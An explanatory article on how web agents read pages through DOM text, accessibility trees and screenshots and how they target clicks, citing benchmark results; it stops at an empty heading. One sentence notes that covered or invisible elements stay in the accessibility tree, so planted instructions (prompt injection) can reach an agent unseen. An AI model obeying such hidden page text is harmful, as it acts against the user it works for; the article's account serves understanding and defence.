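# How web agents read pages and act on them: DOM text, accessibility trees and screenshots

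## How a browser agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser agent, also called a web agent, is a language model that operates a web browser for a user. People use these agents to fill in forms, shop and manage accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models and developer tools for building them. A language model takes in text (and usually images) and produces text, so it cannot press a button on a web page by itself. Software called the harness connects the model to the browser. It sends the model a description of the current page and executes the command the model writes in response.

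Whoever builds the harness chooses an observation space and an action space. The observation space is the set of forms in which the model can receive a page, such as its code, an outline of its controls or a screenshot. The action space is the set of commands the model can issue, along with the way a command specifies its target. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing agents by the same two choices.

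### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to apply for a junior archivist's post on a city library's website. The harness opens the listing and captures the page. The model receives the capture and the user's request, then returns a command, in this case to click the "Apply" button. The harness clicks the button, the browser loads an application form, and the harness captures the form for the model to choose the next command. The loop ends when the agent completes the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop. Developers can also set a limit. The sample code in OpenAI's computer-use guide, for example, stops after twenty responses from the model.

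An agent may take several actions before it sees the page again. OpenAI's computer tool, for instance, can return a click in a search box together with a word to type there, and the application sends back a screenshot only after the last action. Actions can also fail. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that tries to click a search button while an auto-complete menu covers it. BrowserGym, the paper's research harness, catches the error and includes the message in the next observation, so that the model can try something else.

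Researchers usually formalise the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decision-making in which the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents. At step t, the site is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ. The agent chooses an action aₜ based on the user's intent i, the current observation oₜ, and its earlier actions a₁ … aₜ₋₁ and observations o₁ … oₜ₋₁. A transition function T then gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives a new observation of that state. The harness has to record the history of actions and observations. If the library's form runs over three pages, the model on page three otherwise has no access to what it typed on page one.

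### Why every observation is partial

WebArena's transitions are deterministic, so the same click in the same state always has the same result. Live websites are less predictable, and *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) allows for chance in the transitions. It also distinguishes temporary from persistent state. Temporary state covers what is in the open page, such as scroll position and open tabs. Persistent state covers data on the server, as well as cookies and other browser storage. An agent reads the page but has no direct access to the data on the server. For example, the library's database records whether the user has already applied for the archivist's post, but the agent can access this information only if the page displays it.

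An agent also can't always tell from the page what its own actions will change. Scrolling changes only temporary state, and the agent can scroll back. Submitting a form changes persistent state, perhaps permanently, and an "Apply" button that opens a blank form looks just like one that sends off a stored CV. Before acting, WebOperator guesses from an element's type and label whether the action will change persistent state. It then checks the network traffic after the click, too late to prevent a change: a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request suggests that the click altered something on the server.

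The browser window also limits what an agent can see in a screenshot. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a button further down the page may be available to a text-reading agent at once, while an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll before it can select the button. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a set of web tasks that depend on images, still defines each observation as partial.

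The model takes seconds, sometimes longer, to choose its next command, and the page can change in the meantime. Jiang and colleagues show this with the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers the spot the agent was about to click. They write Bind(a, s) for the element or value that a command a refers to when the page is in state s. If the page changes from s to s′ while the model is deciding, and Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′), the same command now has a different target. A change can cause harm even if nothing on the page moves. For example, the price beside a "Buy" button can rise, or a one-time code can expire. Browsers offer outside software no standard way to freeze a page while the model decides.

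### One button in several forms

The library's server sends the browser a file of HTML, the markup language in which tags such as `<button>` describe the parts of a page. On many modern sites this file is only a start. The one for the archivist's post contains no "Apply" button at all, just an empty container and a script:

```html
<div id="apply-box"></div>
<script src="/listing.js"></script>
```

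The browser turns the file into the Document Object Model, or DOM, a live tree in memory with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. The script then runs, asks the server whether the post is still open, and inserts new elements into that tree. Written back out as text, this part of the DOM now reads:

```html
<form action="/jobs/1042/apply" method="post">
  <button type="submit" class="btn btn-green">Apply</button>
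</form>
<a href="/jobs/1042/details">Full description</a>
```

In work on agents, "HTML" usually means this later text, after the scripts have run. Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, the documentation for a service that captures pages for automated use, notes that a browser may count a page as loaded before its scripts have finished, so an early capture can come back empty or incomplete. The remedy is to wait until network activity stops or a particular element appears.

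Next the browser applies the style rules, works out the size and position of every box (layout) and fills in the pixels (painting). Suppose this makes the button green, 96 pixels wide and 40 high, with its top left corner at (592, 620) in a window of 1280 by 720 pixels. Coordinates are measured right and down from the window's top left corner, so the button's centre is at (640, 640). None of these numbers appears in the markup above. A screenshot copies the painted window, including the button as a rectangle of green pixels with the word "Apply" inside.

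From the DOM the browser also builds the accessibility tree, a structure for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, an object in this tree has four properties: a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state, such as checked or collapsed. Playwright, a browser automation library, prints the tree for agents in a format that would render the listing like this:

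```
- button "Apply" [ref=e12]
- link "Full description" [ref=e13]
```

The form's address and the green style are gone. Playwright added the label in square brackets so that the model can cite it when it acts.

The name in such a line can differ from the text on the button. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a working draft from the web's main standards body, sets out the order in which a browser looks for a name. The browser first checks whether the developer has referenced another element as the label. It then checks the `aria-label` attribute, a name that the developer writes only for assistive software, followed by HTML's native labels, the text inside the element, and finally a tooltip. If the library's developer had written `aria-label="Start application"` into the button's tag, the line would read `button "Start application"`, the screen would still show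 "Apply", and the DOM text would contain both.

The W3C also defines "hidden" more narrowly than a sighted person would. Elements with the style `display:none` or the attribute `aria-hidden="true"` count as hidden, but elements that are fully transparent, off-screen or behind something else do not. If a cookie banner slides up two seconds after the library's page loads and covers the bottom 120 pixels of the window, a person can no longer see the "Apply" button, but its line in the tree stays the same. The rule is sensible for screen readers, but it also means that an agent can receive text no user would notice, including planted instructions (prompt injection).

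The term "accessibility tree" covers several formats, because each harness prints its own version. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) uses two. The richer one has lines such as `[12]: button 'All Store Views' hasPopup: menu`, which show that a click will open a menu. The simpler one has `[12]: <button> "All Store Views"`, which omits that information. Cloudflare's service drops generic nodes by default and returns them on request, and WebArena can limit any of its formats to the part of the page in the window. Much of this trimming is meant to reduce the number of tokens, the small units of text or image that a model reads.

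Each form keeps some facts about the button and its surroundings and loses others:

| | DOM text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Clear from a tag such as `<button>`; missing for a plain `<div>` that a script has made clickable | Stated, where the markup supplies it | A guess from appearance |
| Name | Visible text and label attributes, side by side | One string, which may differ from the visible text | Visible text only |
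| State | In part, through attributes such as `disabled` | Stated | As far as the design shows it |
| Position | Absent, unless the harness adds it | Absent, unless the harness adds it | Kept |
| Overlap | Not stated | Not stated; covered elements stay in | Kept: the top layer is what shows |
| Colour | Hints in class names and style rules | Absent | Kept |
| Link destination | Kept | Absent from the sample lines above; a harness can add it | Absent |
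| Content outside the window | Kept, unless the harness trims it | Kept, unless the harness trims it | Absent until the agent scrolls |

Developers can use styles and scripts to turn a `<div>` into a button, but Kulikowski and More note in *Build agent-friendly websites* that it may still look like any other container in the DOM. A screenshot shows where the button is but not what it will do. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) explains that screenshots of the browser window also omit certain dropdown menus, which come from the operating system rather than the page. The model then seems to fail at using a menu that the screenshot didn't show.

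Products differ in how they read pages. Kang and colleagues classify OpenAI's Operator as working from screenshots and the open-source Browser Use as working from the DOM. They classify the WebSurfer component of Microsoft's AutoGen as relying on the accessibility tree, with marked-up screenshots to help it act.

### Three ways to name the target

Having decided to press "Apply", the model must express that decision as something the harness can execute on the right element. This step is called grounding, and there are three common ways to do it. In the formats of Playwright's agent tools, Anthropic's computer tool and Playwright's programming library, the commands look like this:

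```
element ID:     browser_click { target: "e12" }
coordinates:    left_click { "coordinate": [640, 640] }
program code:   await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Apply' }).click()
```

With element IDs, grounding becomes what Zhou and colleagues call an n-way classification problem, in which the observation shows n labelled elements and the model returns one label. If WebArena's observation contains `[1582] Add to Cart`, the command `click [1582]` presses that button, and neither the model nor the harness has to work out which element the command refers to.

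To click by coordinate, the model has to find the button in the screenshot and estimate a point on it. Any point inside the 96-by-40 rectangle will work. Harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them, so they must then scale the model's coordinates back up. If the real window measures 1920 by 1080 pixels and the model received it at 1280 by 720, the harness has to multiply both coordinates by 1.5, so that (640, 640) becomes (960, 960). Without this step, the click lands 320 pixels too far left and 320 too high. Anthropic's guide calls the scaling "straightforward but critical" and lists a scaling mismatch among the first things to check when every click misses in the same direction.

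When an agent acts through program code, the browser finds the target. The line above tells Playwright to search the live page for a button named "Apply" and click it. Code can also describe targets that no ready-made command covers. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show all three ways to click an "Upvote" button on a forum page: `click("169")`, `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`, and a few lines of Python that find the form containing the text "17705" and take the first button in it. The Python is the most expressive, but the model must know something about the page's structure to write it. Code can also contain loops and conditions, so one command can replace many. OpenAI's guide recommends code execution for its GPT-6 Astra model and keeps structured mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative.

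The risk of that freedom is that the harness runs whatever the model writes. OpenAI tells developers to run such scripts in an isolated environment. BrowserGym lets its users restrict the model to a fixed list of commands, each of which the harness translates into trusted code. *WorkArena* (2024) describes BrowserGym as offering ID commands, coordinate commands and unrestricted Python.

Code is not quite parallel to the other two, though, because a script still has to identify the button, and it can do so by coordinates. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model writes Python that moves the mouse to a point it has read off a screenshot. Grounding depends on the expression the script uses to identify the button.

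### Why the two choices depend on each other

Playwright assigns the label "e12" when it takes the snapshot. The label isn't in the library's page, so the model can cite it only because it appears in the snapshot. Under Playwright's instructions, an agent takes a snapshot, finds the element's reference, and passes that reference to the click. An agent that receives only a plain screenshot has no IDs to cite, while one that receives only `button "Apply"` has no basis for choosing (640, 640) over any other point.

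Harness builders can link page text to screen positions in either direction. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes an option that prints each element's box as left edge, top edge, width and height. For the "Apply" button that would be `[box=592,620,96,40]`, which puts the centre at x = 592 + 96/2 = 640 and y = 620 + 40/2 = 640. In the other direction, BrowserGym supplies boxes that match the pixels of its screenshot, so a harness can draw numbered frames over the controls and the model can answer with a number, a technique called Set-of-Marks. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude page structure as well as screenshots and coordinates.

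An agent that writes Playwright code can skip the snapshot if it already knows an element, because it can describe the element directly. It might read "Apply" off a screenshot and guess that a button of that name exists. The guess would work on the library's page but fail on the version with `aria-label="Start application"`, because Playwright's search by role and name uses the accessible name.

The pairing also affects what happens when a page changes before the command arrives. Playwright's references are valid only until the page changes, and a command that uses an outdated one fails with a message advising a new snapshot. Coordinates don't expire, so if the cookie banner has slid over the "Apply" button and put "Accept all" at the same spot, a click at (640, 640) accepts the cookies without any error. A harness can guard against this. For example, the driver in one of OpenAI's tutorials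 measures the permitted control again just before clicking and refuses to click if the point is no longer inside it. Jiang and colleagues note that IDs can also fail, because an element's identifier or visibility can change.

Advocates of accessibility trees and trimmed page text argue that a model acts best on a short list of named controls, each with an ID it can cite exactly. Advocates of screenshots argue that designers build websites for people to look at, so an agent should work from the rendered page with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Others think each input has gaps that another can fill, so they would give the agent several at once, along with direct tools where a website provides them.

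## The case for accessibility trees and trimmed page text

Advocates of text argue first that it makes clicks more accurate. A model that cites an element ID can still choose the wrong control, but it can't choose the right one and then click in the wrong place, as it can when it estimates coordinates from a screenshot. Playwright's documentation also describes its own references as exact and coordinates as approximate, but it gives no measurements.

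A harness that sends text can also include the whole page, so the agent doesn't need to scroll. *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when an essential link was not visible at the top of a page, agents tended to scroll up and down without making progress. Its harness therefore sends the whole page and removes the scroll command.

Software can also compare two pieces of text line by line. AgentLab, a toolkit for running experiments in BrowserGym (Le Sellier De Chezelles et al.), replays an agent's recorded actions and shows the differences between the old and new prompts, so a researcher can see what has changed on a live site since the first run. A harness can use the same kind of comparison to save tokens, because after most actions it could send a few changed lines instead of the whole page. In *Region4Web*, Kwon and Lee (2026) analysed recorded tasks on 137 real websites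 and found that 52.9% of steps within a page changed nothing in its DOM, and that 74.4%, including those, changed less than 5% of it.

Text also works with models that can't process images, and it may help some that can. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that accepts both text and images, on 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The model completed 7.0% of the tasks from screenshots and 15.6% from a plain accessibility tree. These results come from one mid-sized model, mostly using desktop programs, and both scores are low.

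### From the browser's tree to the model's text

BrowserGym drives Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. It gives every HTML element a unique ID, called a `bid`, and writes it into both the DOM and the accessibility tree. It obtains both structures through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets outside software inspect and control a running browser. The request for the accessibility tree is `Accessibility.getFullAXTree`, a name that appears in Chromium's copy of the code for Puppeteer, another automation library.

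Puppeteer by default keeps only the nodes it classes as interesting. BrowserGym passes the tree on almost untouched and leaves the filtering to whoever builds the agent, with some ready-made functions for people who want a simple conversion. Kwon and Lee describe what that conversion does. It removes nodes that have no accessible content. Among them is every node without properties whose role is `generic` (the role of a plain container such as a `<div>`) or `none` (an element with no meaning for assistive software). It then prints each remaining node on a line of its own, in the order ID, role, name and value, and indents the line to show the node's place in the tree. The first page of the library's application form might come out like this:

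```
[18] main
    [21] heading 'Junior archivist: application'
    [25] textbox 'Full name' value='Ana Reyes'
    [31] button 'Continue'
```

The DevTools output has no information about what a person can see, so BrowserGym adds it. BrowserGym first appeared in *WorkArena*, where it gave each element a yes-or-no visibility flag. It now gives each element a number between 0 and 1 for the share of it that is visible. An agent builder can use this number to leave out whatever is off-screen, or ignore it and send everything.

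A full page can take up too many tokens to send. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens and the raw DOM 1,000,000, while research teams that fine-tune open models often have room for about 8,000. Their prompting tools shrink the prompt until it fits. By default, the tools can drop older steps from the history or cut the page from the bottom. Cutting the page gives up one of the main advantages of text, because the agent again sees only the top of the page, and this time it can't scroll to the rest.

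Playwright MCP is built on the same idea. It is a server that offers Playwright's commands to models through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Most of its commands return a fresh snapshot of the accessibility tree. It assigns a reference to every node in the tree, including headings and list items, and adds a prefix to references for elements inside an embedded frame (`f1e12` is an element in the first frame).

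A Playwright reference expires when the page changes, whereas a `bid` stays with its element. Expiry keeps the model from acting on an old snapshot, but it makes it harder to follow an element from one step to the next, which a harness must do to send only the changes.

For long pages, Playwright MCP can return only part of the accessibility tree. The model can request the tree down to a certain depth, or only the branch under one element. It can also search the snapshot with `browser_find`, which returns the matching lines with a little context and their path from the root. A search uses few tokens, but it only works if the model picks the right words. A search for "Apply" could miss a button whose accessible name is "Start application". Playwright's documentation recommends `browser_find` for large pages because a full snapshot would use far more tokens. It also describes the token use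 of snapshots as low, which can't be true of a 100,000-token tree.

### How filtering can separate a price from its button

The sample page in Playwright's documentation is a to-do list with two checkboxes, both named "Toggle Todo". One is in the "Buy groceries" list item and the other is in the "Water flowers" list item. The model can tell them apart only because each list item has its own indented block.

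List items survive BrowserGym's conversion because they have a role of their own. Plain `<div>` containers often don't. Suppose the library sells three old photographs of the city in its online shop. Each photograph has a card with a picture, a price and, if it is in stock, a "Buy" button. The developer has marked the pictures as decoration, so they don't appear in the tree. The third photograph has sold out. With every container kept, and IDs shown only for containers and buttons, the tree reads:

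```
[30] generic
    [31] generic
        StaticText '£12'
        [33] button 'Buy'
    [34] generic
        StaticText '£18'
        [36] button 'Buy'
    [37] generic
        StaticText '£25'
```

None of the `generic` nodes has a name or any other property, so the conversion removes them all:

```
StaticText '£12'
[33] button 'Buy'
StaticText '£18'
[36] button 'Buy'
StaticText '£25'
```

If a user asks for the £18 photograph, the right button is 36, but the second version doesn't show that. If the designer had put each button above its price, and the first photograph had sold out rather than the third, the filtered text would be the same apart from the ID numbers, but the first button would belong to the £18 photograph. A model that reads the second version has to guess the layout. If it guesses wrong, it buys the wrong photograph, even though it clicks exactly the button it chose.

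To prevent this, Kwon and Lee change the rule to keep an empty container if it has at least two branches and each branch contains something visible. The new rule keeps containers 31 and 34, which each hold a price and a button, and container 30, which holds all three cards. It removes container 37 because that container groups nothing. The model's input gains two levels of indentation, and the model can read the answer directly from it.

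They make two other changes to BrowserGym's conversion. They identify nodes by IDs that stay the same while the page changes, either the `bid` or the browser's own number for the DOM node, so that the harness can match elements between steps. They also copy an image's file address or a link's destination from the DOM when the element has no name.

### Cleaning up the text and the commands

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how far a plain agent could get if they changed only what the model reads and what it may do. They write the arrangement as

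π(g(aₜ) | hₜ) = π_LLM(aₜ | f(hₜ))

Here hₜ is the history of observations up to step t. A set of rules, f, rewrites that history before the model reads it. The model, π_LLM, chooses a command aₜ, and a second set of rules, g, translates it into an action the browser can execute. The full agent, π, therefore has no second model to plan or check its work, and its prompt contains no worked examples.

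AgentOccam removes repetition from the page text. In WebArena's tree, a link to the user's account appears once as `link [1312] 'My Account'` and again as `StaticText [761] 'My Account'`, so AgentOccam merges the two. It converts tables and lists to Markdown, a light text format, which removes labels such as "gridcell" from every entry. It also asks the model to mark the elements that matter for the task. On later steps, the agent sees only those elements from the old page, along with their ancestors, siblings and descendants.

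Yang and colleagues changed the commands just as much. They removed those for scrolling, hovering, pressing key combinations, switching tabs and typing in web addresses. They added commands for taking notes, returning to the home page, and starting or abandoning a branch of a plan. To choose from a drop-down menu, the model now clicks the option directly instead of opening the menu first.

With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent completed 43.1% of WebArena's 812 tasks, up from 16.5% for the plain agent that came with the benchmark. On WebVoyager, which uses real websites, it beat the previous best agent by 2.4 points on tasks with definite answers. These are 2024 results with a model that is now old, but the measurements Yang and colleagues took along the way are still instructive. They added the changes one at a time, each on top of the last:

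| Version | Observation tokens per step | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain WebArena agent | 2,210 | 6.2 |
| Fewer commands | 1,652 | 13.3 |
| No scrolling, whole page shown | 3,376 | 12.7 |
| Repetition removed | 2,891 | 12.0 |
| Key elements kept from earlier pages | 3,051 | 8.6 |
| Planning commands | 2,931 | 9.0 |

The finished agent reads about a third more text per step than the plain one, because cleaning the page offset only part of the text added by showing all of it. AgentOccam is therefore evidence for complete and tidy page text, and weaker evidence for short page text. The command list and the planning also changed, so it is hard to say how much of the 26.6-point gain comes from the page format. Removing repetition improved results on every type of site except GitLab, where the agent sometimes overlooked simpler solutions. The smaller command list may have hurt results on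 tasks that span several sites, where switching tabs is useful. Success on those tasks fell from 16.7% to 14.6%, but that is a difference of only one task out of 48.

### Sorting a page into regions and layers

AgentOccam's rules treat a page as a collection of elements. Kwon and Lee think the agent should first see what each part of the page is for. In the recorded tasks they studied, pages averaged 2,473 DOM nodes, while the median number of actions per page in a task was six. Successive actions tended to be close together in the tree. An agent filling in the library's form has little use for the full text of the footer, though it may need to know that a footer exists.

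Region4Web uses a small neural network that works upwards from the ends of the tree and either keeps or cuts each link between a parent and a child. The resulting pieces are the page's regions, such as a search form or a product card. A small language model then writes two short descriptions of each region, one of its purpose and one of its current state (for instance, that it shows a product at $19.99 with an "Add to Cart" button).

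A second component, PageDigest, controls what the agent sees. When the agent arrives on a new page, its own model reads the descriptions and picks the regions that look relevant. The harness prints those regions in full, with IDs, and gives only the purpose of each of the others. While the agent stays on the page, the harness updates the text with whatever is added, removed or changed. If the model has picked badly, it can use the `view_all` command to see every region in full.

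Across four models on WebArena, PageDigest cut the observation from 6,437 tokens to 3,671 on average and raised success by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1 went from 45.2% to 47.5%. The token saving is substantial, but choosing the regions uses up part of it, and GPT-5.1's median total over a whole task fell by 25%. The gain in success is small and uneven, with GPT-5.1 doing better on shopping, GitLab and map tasks and worse on Reddit and content management.

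An experiment on a 165-task subset separates the regions from the trimming:

| GPT-5.1 with | Success | Observation tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary tree | 48.5% | 5,410 |
| Regions, nothing left out | 50.3% | 5,922 |
| Trimming by element, no regions | 46.1% | 4,013 |
| Regions and trimming (PageDigest) | 53.9% | 3,814 |

One task is worth 0.6 points here, so the regions alone account for three extra tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between the last two rows is more persuasive, because the two versions are about the same length but the one that kept the regions together solved 13 more tasks.

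Takeshita and colleagues address a different weakness of the tree: it doesn't identify overlays such as the library's cookie banner. A11y-Compressor looks for these first. If new elements appear on an otherwise unchanged screen, it scores them by role and name and may put them in a separate block headed "MODAL". When a screen has just loaded and there is no earlier screen to compare it with, A11y-Compressor looks for words such as "cookie", "consent" and "accept".

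It then removes duplicates and shortens long paragraphs, keeping the passage around a keyword from the user's request or, if there is no keyword, only the opening characters. Finally, it sorts the elements from top left to bottom right and groups them into areas such as a taskbar or the main content. These steps all follow fixed rules, which Takeshita and colleagues wrote after studying 145 screens in nine categories of application.

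With the compressed accessibility tree, the average input fell from 8,757 tokens to 1,910, and the success rate rose from 15.6% to 20.7%. In one task, the agent had to get past a privacy dialog on an airline's website. Using a screenshot, it recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong places. With the ordinary accessibility tree, it tried to fill in the flight search behind the dialog. With the compressed tree, it switched on the required consents, confirmed them and continued with the task.

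These figures are weaker evidence for web agents. Only 44 of the 358 tasks were in Chrome, where the number solved rose from eight to eleven, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The agent also clicked by coordinates, and the original tree gave each element's top left corner and size, while the compressed one gave its centre. Takeshita and colleagues suspect that this change alone prevented some missed clicks. An agent that clicks by ID would not benefit from it.

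They also tested LineRetriever, an earlier method in which a language model picks out the relevant lines of the tree. It cut the input to 3,096 tokens, and the agent solved 15.1% of tasks, slightly fewer than with the full tree. This result, the third row of Kwon and Lee's table, and AgentOccam's longer observations make it doubtful that shorter input helps by itself. Some strong models also do better with the page's full HTML. The best argument for trimming is that a good trimmer removes clutter while preserving the connections between elements, and makes the agent cheaper to run.

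### When the site's markup is incomplete

The browser builds the accessibility tree from the site's markup, so a harness that trims the tree can't restore information the markup lacks. A shopping-basket icon without a label becomes a button with no name. A date picker made of `<div>` elements may appear as a column of numbers, with no sign that they are clickable or which one is selected. A map or chart drawn on a canvas, an area of the page that a script fills with pixels, may appear as a single node or not at all. Kwon and Lee acknowledge that their method gets weaker cues from canvas pages and from markup that doesn't describe its content.

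WebAIM, an organisation that promotes web accessibility, scans the home pages of the top million websites each year. In 2026 it detected an average of 56.1 accessibility errors per page, up from 51 in 2025. This is less damaging to the case for accessibility trees than it sounds, because many of the errors don't affect an agent that reads text. In 2025, 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page were text with too little contrast against its background (WebAIM, 2025). Such text is hard to read for people with poor eyesight, and possibly for a model reading a screenshot, but in the accessibility tree it is the same as any other text.

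Some of the remaining errors matter a great deal to agents. In 2025, WebAIM found empty buttons on 29.6% of home pages and empty links on 45.4%. Over a third of form inputs (34.2%), about two per page on average, had no proper label. The average page also had 11 images without a text alternative, and 44% of those images were links. Shopping sites, where an agent might be spending its user's money, averaged 71.2 errors of all kinds, compared with 37.2 on government sites.

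Labels added for accessibility can be faulty too. WebAIM found that 35% of menus built with ARIA, the attributes that describe elements to assistive software, created barriers because other necessary markup or behaviour was missing. All these counts come from an automated checker, which can't detect every failure. They also cover only home pages, so the forms and checkouts where agents do much of their work could be better or worse.

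Defenders of text have two replies. The first is that a harness can look in the DOM for information missing from the accessibility tree. Kwon and Lee do this by copying in the addresses of unnamed images and links, so an agent can guess what a nameless link to `/basket` does. BrowserGym makes such repairs easy because an element has the same ID in both structures. The addresses help only if the developer chose informative names, unlike `img_0043.png`. The harness also can't detect a deliberately misleading label.

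There is little evidence yet on how well such repairs work across the live web. Kwon and Lee tested their agents only on WebArena, whose sites have consistently good trees. For training data, however, they had GPT-5 mini divide 21,967 pages from real websites into regions and then check the results. Only 2,052 pages passed with every region intact. They blame most of the failures on messy websites rather than on the model.

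The second reply is that site owners can repair their own pages, which would help both disabled visitors and agents. The repairs are often technically simple. A developer can name an icon button with a single attribute, and WebAIM says that proven solutions to the common problems are readily available. But the number of errors rose over the past year even though those solutions already existed. Agents that place orders may give shops a commercial reason to label their buttons, but until that happens, agents have to work with existing pages.

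Neither reply helps much with canvas. A script draws the lines and labels as pixels and creates no elements for them, so the DOM contains no more information about them than the accessibility tree does. A site owner can add a text description, but describing every point on an interactive map takes much more work than naming a button. Playwright's advice is to take a screenshot as well for canvas applications, charts and pages that consist mostly of images.

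## The case for screenshots and mouse coordinates

A map drawn on a canvas barely appears in the DOM, but a screenshot shows it just as the user sees it. Screenshots also show icons without accessibility labels and date pickers made of `<div>` elements. Designers build web pages for people to look at, and they check their work by looking at it. A page's owner also has the most reason to keep its visible form correct, because a missing button will probably bring complaints within a day, while a missing accessibility label can go unnoticed for years.

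People use computers by looking at a screen and using a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent that receives the same image and can make the same movements should in principle need nothing else, leaving sound aside. They think page text is a poor substitute because developers supply accessibility labels voluntarily, so many are missing or wrong, and because a full HTML document contains a lot that is irrelevant to the user. They also cite an earlier finding that a page's HTML can take up to ten times as many tokens as a picture of it.

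Sighted people use websites by looking at them, so what appears on the screen is usually enough. The argument for screenshots needs only this claim. Calling the rendered page complete and free of anything irrelevant goes too far, because a screenshot of the library's job listing doesn't show where the "Full description" link leads, and it includes any advertisements on the page.

Screenshots also work outside the browser. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents on 300 tasks across Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Their harness can supply accessibility trees, but they ran their main experiments on screenshots alone because every platform can produce them. Trees vary between systems and applications, and some are incomplete or unavailable. This matters less on the web, where the browser builds a tree for every page, but some web tasks include steps outside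 the page. To attach a CV to the library's form, for example, an agent may have to choose a file in an operating system window, which is visible in a screenshot of the whole desktop but missing from the page's tree.

Screenshots also show the agent what its user sees. If a cookie banner covers the "Apply" button, the screenshot shows the banner, while the accessibility tree still lists the button. A user who watches the agent or looks through its saved screenshots can follow what it did without learning to read a tree.

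### From the screen to a click

Suppose the library's catalogue has a slider for choosing a range of years, with a handle 12 pixels wide, and the agent's screen is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels. The harness takes a screenshot and usually shrinks it, because model providers limit image size. Anthropic limits images for its Claude 4.6 models to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. At full size, this screenshot has about 3.7 million pixels. If the harness sends it at that size, the service shrinks it without reporting an error, and the model's coordinates may no longer match the image size the harness expects. Anthropic advises developers to shrink screenshots themselves and suggests starting with 1,280 by 720.

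A vision encoder, a type of neural network, then turns the image into numbers a language model can process. LLaVA, an open model, began with images 336 pixels on a side, but a screenshot often needs more than 1,000 to be legible. Gou and colleagues adapted LLaVA by cutting each screenshot into up to 36 squares, each 224 pixels on a side. Six rows of six squares cover 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, and nine rows of four cover a tall screen of 896 by 2,016. The encoder processes each square separately, and a marker at the end of each row helps preserve the layout for the language model.

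The language model can then write the location as ordinary text. In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to give answers such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", meaning 49% of the way across the image and 40% of the way down. Two decimal places are too coarse for the slider, because the edge of its handle is only 6 pixels from the handle's centre. On a screen 2,560 pixels wide, 0.01 is 25.6 pixels, so rounding alone can put a click 12.8 pixels off. Gou and colleagues' model, UGround, writes whole pixel numbers instead.

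The harness then scales the model's coordinates back up, multiplying each by the screen's size divided by the image's. If it has shrunk the screenshot to 1,280 by 720, it doubles both coordinates. The handle is only 6 pixels wide in the image. If the model misses its centre by 5 pixels to one side, the click lands 10 pixels off-centre on the real screen, outside the handle. With the full-size image, a click 5 pixels off-centre would still have hit the handle.

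This arithmetic assumes that the model is off by the same number of image pixels at both sizes. If its error halved along with the image, the click would land in the same place. Anthropic's internal tests suggest that models don't fully compensate, because performance fell as screenshots needed more compression. A smaller control also has less detail, so the model may not recognise it.

Mac screenshots often have two pixels for every unit the browser uses to position a click. If the 2,560-pixel screenshot came from such a Mac, it would span only 1,280 of those units. Coordinates from the shrunken image would already be correct, and a harness that doubled them would miss. The harness therefore has to scale coordinates to the browser's click units, not to the original screenshot's pixels.

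### What the developers' tools receive and return

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools that work from screenshots:

| Tool | What the model receives | What the model returns | How it gives a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A screenshot after each batch of actions | Mouse and keyboard actions | In pixels of the screenshot |
| Anthropic | An image when it requests a screenshot or a zoomed view; a short text such as "OK" after most other actions | One or more of 17 commands | As x and y, for example [512, 742] |
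| Google | A new screenshot after an action | An action for the harness to execute | Relative to the size of the image |

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends sending screenshots at their original size, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. Even a 4K screenshot (3,840 by 2,160, or about 8.3 million pixels) fits within that limit, so developers willing to pay for the tokens don't need to shrink it. Orgo, a company that provides virtual computers for agents, warns that if developers shrink screenshots for OpenAI's tool and don't scale the coordinates back up, clicks will land short of their targets without causing an error.

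OpenAI shows that GPT-6 Astra can instead act through code. It writes either Python that controls the mouse and keyboard through the PyAutoGUI library or JavaScript that operates a browser through Playwright, and it gets text or images back. Playwright lets the model query the page's elements directly, so a good result with Playwright wouldn't show what the model can do from screenshots alone.

Claude can also send commands in batches. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation says the harness should run them in order and stop if one fails, because text typed after a click goes wherever the click put the cursor. This protects only against failures the harness can detect. A click just outside a search box still counts as successful, so the harness types the text anyway, and the mistake is visible only in the next screenshot.

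In Google's *Computer use* documentation, the harness scales the model's relative coordinates to the browser window. Relative positions stay correct even if a service shrinks the screenshot before it reaches the model. This avoids the coordinate mismatch that Anthropic warns about, though shrinking the image still removes detail.

### Training a model to find a button

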